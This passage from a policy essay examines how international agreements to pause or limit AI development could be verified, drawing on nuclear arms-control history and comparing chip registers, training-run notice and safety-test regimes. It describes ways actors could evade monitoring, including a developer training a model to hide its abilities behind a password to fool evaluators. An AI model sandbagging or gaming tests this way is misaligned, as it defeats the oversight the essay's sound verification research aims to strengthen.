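Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, accepted that some tests might escape notice, but he thought it was riskier to let every country test freely. The military chiefs had the same evidence but wanted to keep testing, and they stressed the uncertainty of detecting underground tests. The preface to Allan Krass's 1985 book on verification observes that such arguments often hide a disagreement about whether arms control is desirable at all.

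A pause would invite the same tactics that opponents used against the nuclear test ban. Daley recalls that they pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The method could work, but its usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and the opponents chose the most alarming ones. Simulations of training at hundreds of scattered sites also describe a real danger, but opponents of a pause could present the worst case as proof that a pause can't be verified.

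Daley suggests that the two sides test verification methods together before their negotiating positions harden. International scientists spent two decades doing this for nuclear tests, and their work later became part of the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a joint study of AI that took as long would be out of date well before it was finished.

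### Why assurance exposes secrets

Khrushchev may have refused inspections to hide Soviet weakness rather than because he planned to cheat. In his memoirs he wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". An honest country can have good reasons to keep inspectors out, but its rival will find it hard to tell whether it is cheating.

Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle to arms control is the need for monitoring that reveals enough to prove compliance but not so much that it endangers the country being watched. Harack and colleagues give the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed UN inspectors partly because he feared that what they learned about his security services would help foreign powers attack his regime.

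Inspecting data centres could expose sensitive information because the same chips may serve customers, laboratories and the armed forces. Inspectors who check that a site is not training a model could also learn how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are. Records that seem harmless today may reveal a laboratory's research schedule if someone combines them with electricity data and job advertisements, or analyses them with a more capable AI system in five years' time.

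Daley describes how the problem can reinforce itself. A government that fears espionage restricts access, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of espionage. A more powerful monitoring system can therefore make an agreement less likely.

Engineers can weaken this cycle by building systems that release a verdict and little else, like the sealed computers in Cankaya's design. Daley would also let the inspected country check what such systems had collected and kept. Harack and colleagues point out that an inspection does not harm security if it reveals only what intelligence agencies already know. Choussat and Khoja rely on this argument, but it probably applies better to a laboratory's general methods than to military uses of its models.

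Gan's game includes only the resources that monitoring consumes, not these losses. If a government valued the secrets it would lose as highly as the money and staff, its total loss from monitoring would double and the agreement in the example could never begin. Even so, rivals have sometimes accepted the exposure. In a 2026 book on arms control, Vaynman finds that states that expect to be deceived may still risk intensive verification, particularly when a change of leader or domestic unrest makes the future uncertain.

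### Treaties without power behind them

Some critics think the attention to verification is misplaced, because they believe states obey treaties only when stronger states force them to. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* bases its case on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). There were five recognised nuclear powers when countries ratified the treaty, and four more states have acquired the bomb since. According to the article, most American allies went without nuclear weapons because they trusted the United States to defend them, and the treaty itself did little to stop states such as North Korea and Pakistan.

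Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, point out that other countries knew Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles between the wars but did nothing effective about it. They expect China to sign an AI agreement and ignore it, while American courts enforce every word of it against American companies. They would rather deny China chips and develop AI as fast as possible. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which also published their article, adds that the US government tends to overlook violations to protect the arms control process.

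The NPT's record is better than the Free Beacon suggests. In March 1963 Kennedy feared that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine do. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before testing a bomb. Nobody can say how much of this is due to the treaty and how much to American protection, but the two worked together. American power gave many countries a reason to sign the treaty, which gave inspectors access.

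A pause would not have to rely on goodwill either. Dodge and Hochberg's own plan depends on American and allied control of advanced chips and the machines that make them, and the same control could support an agreement to pause. Their plan also does nothing about the danger that an American company will build an AI system it can't control, which is why many people want a pause.

The sceptics have a stronger case about what happens after a violation. Versailles did not fail for lack of detection. A paper from the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of arms control specialists, says that the response to violations has probably been the weakest part of verification regimes, and cites North Korea, Iraq and Iran. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles is another warning. Its inspections ended in 2001, as the text provided, and Americans became aware of a Russian violation only after 2010, according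 to the Foreign Service Journal (2020). The United States stayed in the treaty until August 2019.

A pause could not survive such a slow reaction, but reacting would be easier. The injured side could let its own companies resume training, which many would be eager to do, without having to go to war or persuade its allies to impose sanctions. The difficulty would be acting on ambiguous evidence without ending a pause that the other side might still be keeping. Daley therefore wants the parties to agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and how to respond, starting with measures such as extra inspections or the loss of market access. If governments waited for an alarm before negotiating these terms, they could easily lose two months. In Gan's baseline example, a delay of that length brings the end of the agreement forward from month 18.9 to month 10.9.

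## How narrower agreements compare

Governments that refuse to stop training might still agree to something narrower. A pause would require them to prove that each country has declared its existing chips, that no new chips go undeclared, that declared chips are not being used for training, that scattered clusters are not training together, that nobody is doing banned research, and that any breach would be detected in time. The fewer of these claims a narrower agreement included, the easier it would be to verify.

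### Advance notice of large training runs

The War on the Rocks essay on test-ban inspections also describes an agreement in which the United States and China would declare any training run above a set size before starting it, and let monitors check it. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters would keep tamper-evident records, which a jointly run secretariat would compare with chip inventories. The essay calls this advance notice "a weaker bargain than a capability cap". Both countries could keep training, but it would be harder for either to surprise the other.

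Under this narrower agreement, nobody would have to verify a research ban, and developers could train models on declared chips. They would have less reason to cheat than under a pause, because they could openly do most of what a pause forbids. Hiding a run would gain them only secrecy, though that could still be worth a great deal to a country that expected to turn a short lead into a lasting one. The essay accepts that such a country would have little reason to sign.

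Monitors would have to check that declared runs were as large as their developers said, and that no large run had gone undeclared. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) explain in *Training Compute Thresholds* that these are very different jobs. They wrote their study of the European Union's AI Act as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, and it does not represent the Commission's position. Under the Act, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will pass 10^25 FLOP.

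To check a declared amount, a regulator can estimate it in two ways:

hardware estimate = number of chips × speed of each chip × share of full speed achieved × time

model estimate = 6 × number of weights × number of tokens in the training text.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Suppose a company trained a model on 10,000 H100s for 100 days at 40 per cent of full speed. The hardware estimate would be about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the model had 400 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the model estimate would be nearly the same, at 3.6 × 10^25. If the company declared only one trillion tokens, the model estimate would fall to 2.4 × 10^24, about a fourteenth of the hardware estimate.

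Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold between the two figures as evidence of a false report, since honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. A company that lied carefully would understate both figures to keep the gap small. The regulator could then check them against the company's electricity use or a cloud provider's billing records.

When a training run is undeclared, the regulator has no figures to compare, so it must start by listing everyone who could have done the run. Erben and colleagues suggest several ways to build this list. Cloud companies could identify their largest customers, much as banks do to prevent money laundering, and chip sellers could report large sales. But about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would need help from other governments. Regulators could also test models on the market and investigate any that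 performed too well for their declared computation. These tests might expose a company selling an unreported model, but not a government that kept its model secret.

An agreement on advance notice still requires a search for hidden chips, although a higher threshold makes the search easier. Running at half their peak speed, 10,000 hidden H100s would need nearly eight months to reach 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the European threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, because the current one covers too many older models that probably pose little systemic risk.

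The agreement also adds a claim about timing. A company may plan its data centres a year before a training run, but it can't be very confident of the run's size until it commits the chips. Erben and colleagues give estimates of that moment ranging from a few days to four weeks before training starts. A rival would have little time to object beforehand, although the run would typically last two to six months. A company that updates its model continuously may never have a clear starting date, so Erben and colleagues suggest requiring notice when it commits to a plan that it expects to pass the threshold within a set period.

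### A register of chip locations

Two governments could agree only to tell each other where their AI chips are. They would still have to prove that they had declared all their existing chips and were declaring all new ones. But the agreement would not cover what the chips were computing, so inspectors would not need network taps, reruns or interviews with researchers.

Most of the work would be the counting, sealing and tracking that a pause would need anyway. Harack and colleagues think the methods for verifying approximate totals of computing power are relatively mature. They also advise governments to start tracking chips now, even if governments keep the records private, because many later agreements would depend on those records.

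The register might still reveal more than a government wanted, because a list of a country's largest data centres is also a list of targets. Harack and colleagues describe a method called cryptographic escrow, in which the government hands over a hash of each entry but keeps the entry secret. If inspectors later challenge the government about a site, it reveals that entry, and they can check it against the hash to confirm that it has not changed. The two sides could begin with long delays before disclosure and shorten them over the years.

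The hash can't show that the original list was complete or true, and a longer delay means a false or incomplete list could go undetected for longer. Governments could reduce the need for secrecy by building AI data centres away from military bases, as Harack et al. and Scher and Thiergart recommend.

With a register, each country would know roughly how quickly the other could train a model, but not whether it was doing so. The register would not restrain anyone. Its main value would be to make a later agreement quicker to start.

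### Development only after safety tests

Under a stricter agreement, developers could train or release a powerful model only after an international body had accepted evidence that it was safe. This would require almost as much verification as a pause, because a developer who skipped the tests would be as hard to find as one who broke a pause. Inspectors would still need to locate the chips, watch for scattered training and raise the alarm in time. They would also have to distinguish approved from unapproved training on declared chips.

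A simple pause stops all training above the limit, so nobody has to judge whether a particular model is safe. If governments instead allow models that pass a test, they have to know that the model in use is the one that passed and that the test measured something important.

The usual way to identify a model is with a hash:

1. The developer loads the model into a protected part of a chip, where only software approved by both sides can run.

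2. The chip calculates a hash of the weights and code, and signs it with its secret key.

3. The evaluators run their tests on that model.

4. When the model goes into use, the chips running it produce another signed hash, and inspectors check that the two match.

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart considered this nearly solved in theory, but not on the hardware of the time. Nvidia's version for the H100 worked on only one chip at a time, whereas large models run on several, and Nvidia had not designed it to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. If existing chips had unfixable flaws, even these basic guarantees could take several years to achieve.

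Matching hashes also prove only that two copies are identical. Developers often alter a model between outside testing and release, and even a harmless correction changes the hash completely. Inspectors would have to repeat the tests after each update or rely on a secure record showing that the changes were small. They would need to know about every running copy too. Scher and Thiergart think the most promising approach is to keep the weights in a few guarded data centres, with enough security to stop the developer's own government from removing them.

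Testers can underestimate a model even if they have identified it correctly. Harack and colleagues discuss how a developer could train a model to show its best abilities only after somebody enters a password. If the password were ten random letters, there would be about 1.4 × 10^14 possibilities, and a tester who tried a million of them would have less than one chance in 100 million of finding it. Inspectors might discover the trick by reading the training code, but that code may be the developer's most valuable secret.

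Evaluators also have a reason to keep their questions secret, because a developer that knows them can train a model to give reassuring answers. But if the questions are secret, the developer can't be sure that the test isn't designed to extract its methods. Harack and colleagues suggest that both sides could use public tests to check what the secret ones measure, but this is still an idea for research.

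Even with perfect security and honest developers, tests may not measure how dangerous a model is. Evaluators can show that a model has an ability by getting the model to use it. If they fail, the model may still have the ability, because they may have asked in the wrong way. Some harms also appear only when a model interacts with the outside world. Scher and Thiergart see securing the tests as mainly a set of narrow technical problems, but expect making them effective to be a long scientific effort.

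A developer may also argue that a model is safe because of the controls around it, such as software that blocks dangerous answers. Inspectors would then have to check those controls for as long as anyone used the model. A safety case could also cover only some uses. A developer might have permission to use a model for its own research but not to let it run a pharmaceutical company, so inspectors would have to verify how people were using the model.

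### Limits on AI systems that do AI research

In their July 2026 letter, the employees asked specifically for ways to pace automated AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean influencing when developers build AI above a specified capability level. A narrower agreement could restrict only the use of AI systems to design and carry out AI research.

Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) propose a conditional version in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The government and industry would first identify which kinds of automated research were likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and chips to other work, such as serving customers, developing new applications, or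 doing research that made further automation safer. Progress might still be much faster than today, but a jump like the one the authors see in the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos would not happen every day.

The plan does not give the thresholds. The Institute for Progress wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI, to develop them with companies and outside experts. Possible measures include how much computing goes to experiments designed by AI, how often people review the work, and how quickly a company's models improve. The institute wants companies to publish most of these figures voluntarily. Voluntary figures may be enough to inform domestic policy, but a rival government would probably not accept a limit that depended on them.

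Davidson (2025), in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, proposes that laboratories watch for early signs that AI is greatly accelerating AI progress, and pause development if they see those signs and don't have protective measures in place. This is stricter than the Institute for Progress's plan, in which crossing a threshold changes how a company uses its resources but does not require it to stop.

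Under an agreement of this kind, a verifier would have to determine who is doing the research rather than whether chips are training. Human researchers could keep training models, while an AI agent doing the same work might break the rules. The agent's computation is ordinary inference, much like that of an agent writing software for a bank. A verifier could not distinguish the two with a power meter, and rerunning the computation would show what the agent wrote but not whether anyone used it to improve an AI model. Inspectors would have to read the work or go inside the laboratory, as under whole-lab inspection.

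Small clusters matter here as well. Suppose 1,000 research agents each write 50 tokens per second, using a model that applies a trillion weights to every token. At two operations per weight, they need

1,000 × 50 × 2 × 10^12 = 10^17 FLOP per second.

That would fully occupy 100 H100s, or about 1,000 if the chips use only a tenth of their arithmetic capacity when writing answers. Satellites would not detect a cluster of either size. The agents would need more chips for their experiments, but they could work on ideas that take little compute to test.

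The Institute for Progress acknowledges that the technology for verifying such targeted limits is immature, and estimates that barely 50 people worldwide are working on it. Without better tools, it says, governments that wanted a reliable agreement today would probably need large-scale inspections or data centre shutdowns, and pacing AI development could then amount to pausing it.

It proposes developing the tools through a consortium of government, industry and philanthropists, which would build a fully verifiable data centre and lend expensive AI hardware to engineers. The consortium would also run a contest between teams with their own small clusters. The teams would make mock agreements about how to use their chips, and could win prizes for cheating without being caught or for proving that another team had cheated. The contest would test the methods against people trying to defeat them,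 and few of the methods have been tested that way so far.

### Limits on AI in weapons

An agreement on AI weapons is much narrower than a pause, so governments would not have to prove most of the claims that a pause involves. They would not have to account for the world's data-centre chips or show that nobody was training a model, but they would have to prove what particular drones, missiles and vehicles could do. Harack and colleagues find that detailed rules for these mobile devices face severe political barriers, which are likely to remain even if the technology improves.

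A government might try to prove any of four things. For two of them, it could open a weapon to show that the AI has no access to the firing mechanism, or that the onboard computer is too weak for the weapon to operate fully on its own. Both seem technically possible. But an enemy could use almost any detail of the design to work out how to defeat the weapon, so armies are unlikely to allow the inspection. Even if the AI has no access to the firing mechanism, another AI system could send the order to fire by radio.

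A government could instead try to prove that the weapon contains an approved model. But the government's engineers might install a different one after the inspectors leave, which Harack and colleagues call the software update problem. Hardware that locked an approved model into a device might prevent this, but nobody is known to have built it. Such hardware would also block the army's legitimate updates, which can be frequent.

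The remaining possibility is to check how the weapon behaved in use. It would record its actions, and the army would send the other side hashes of the records, perhaps during the war. Neutral investigators could examine the full records later, even years afterward. This needs no speculative technology, but the investigators would learn about the army's operations as well as its compliance. Delaying the examination would protect those secrets, though a violation would then go undiscovered until long after the fighting.

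Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but an inspector would also find it very hard to check whether a drone had followed this principle. Rules for military AI that runs in data centres would be easier to verify, because inspectors could use the methods developed for other declared chips.

### The claims side by side

The table shows which of the claims in a pause each agreement keeps. "Changed" means the parties would have to prove a different version of the claim.

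| What the parties must prove | Advance notice | Chip register | Safety tests first | Limits on AI doing AI research | Limits on AI weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing chips are declared | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| New chips are not escaping | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Declared chips are not training | Changed: no undeclared large runs | No | Changed: no unapproved runs | Changed: no automated research above the limit | No |
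| Scattered clusters are not training together | Changed: no undeclared joint runs | No | Changed: no unapproved joint runs | Changed: no hidden research agents | No |
| Nobody is doing banned research | No | No | No | Changed: only research by AI is restricted | No |
| A breach would come to light in time | Yes | Yes, but less urgently | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New claims | Declared sizes are true and notice comes early enough | None | The tested model is the one in use, and the tests measure what matters | People still do or supervise as much of the work as agreed | The weapon contains the approved model and follows the rules in use |

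### Where to start

One reason to start with a narrow agreement is that it would be quicker to set up and less disruptive. A chip register could use existing inspection methods and would interfere little with ordinary work. Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash programme to check computation at a few important data centres would take about a year, while a more robust system covering more chips would take one to three years. A notice agreement could begin with the few sites able to do the largest training runs and expand as the equipment became available.

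A narrower agreement would also give governments practice. Harack and colleagues point out that important parts of nuclear agreements had to be revised before they worked. A mistake that would be embarrassing in a notice agreement could, in a pause, make one country think the other was secretly racing ahead. An early agreement could exempt a few sensitive sites or use neutral inspectors at first, then become stricter as both sides gained confidence.

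Such exemptions are more tolerable when the limit is loose. An exempt site with 10,000 H100s would take months to exceed a notice threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but could break a pause with a limit of 10^24 FLOP over a weekend. A government nervous about inspections could therefore keep a few sites closed to inspectors without making a notice agreement worthless.

The argument against narrower agreements is that most of them would still require finding hidden chips. The Institute for Progress accepts that technical verification works only if each side is confident that the other has no large unreported data centres, and it wants US intelligence agencies to develop ways of finding them. Negotiators who chose advance notice over a pause would avoid much of the argument about which work to permit, but they would still have to search for secret sites.

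They would also get less in return. Two countries could comply with a notice agreement and still each build the model that the other feared. While countries practised on a weaker agreement, AI could keep making the advances that the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would halt. A later pause would also be harder to verify, because chips would accumulate and algorithms would improve. OpenAI aims to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, which may leave little time for practice.

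A narrower rule can also require more intrusive checks than a broad one. Harack and colleagues contrast blunt controls, such as limits on how owners may arrange their chips, with detailed checks of each computation. Blunt controls reveal little about what a country is doing but obstruct both legitimate and forbidden work. Detailed checks can leave legitimate work alone, but they require giving inspectors or their machines much more information. If the tools for detailed checks are not ready when a danger becomes obvious, governments may find it easier to agree on a crude halt than on a targeted limit.

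Fist and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are not certain that even pacing would do more good than harm, partly because governments might regulate badly. They therefore favour preparations that would still be useful if the danger turned out to be small. For example, they suggest that American and Chinese officials use their new dialogue to discuss verification methods. They also suggest tightening controls on chips and chip-making machines, which they think could help extend the American lead from about eight months to more than two years. These two preparations may conflict, because China may not want to help design inspections while the United States is trying to extend its lead.

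A chip register is the easiest starting point to defend, because a pause would need one, and so would every other agreement here except the one on weapons. Advance notice would be a sensible next step if governments believed dangerous models were several years away. If they thought such models were only months away, they would have better reason to go straight from the register to a pause, and to switch off any data centre they could not yet monitor.
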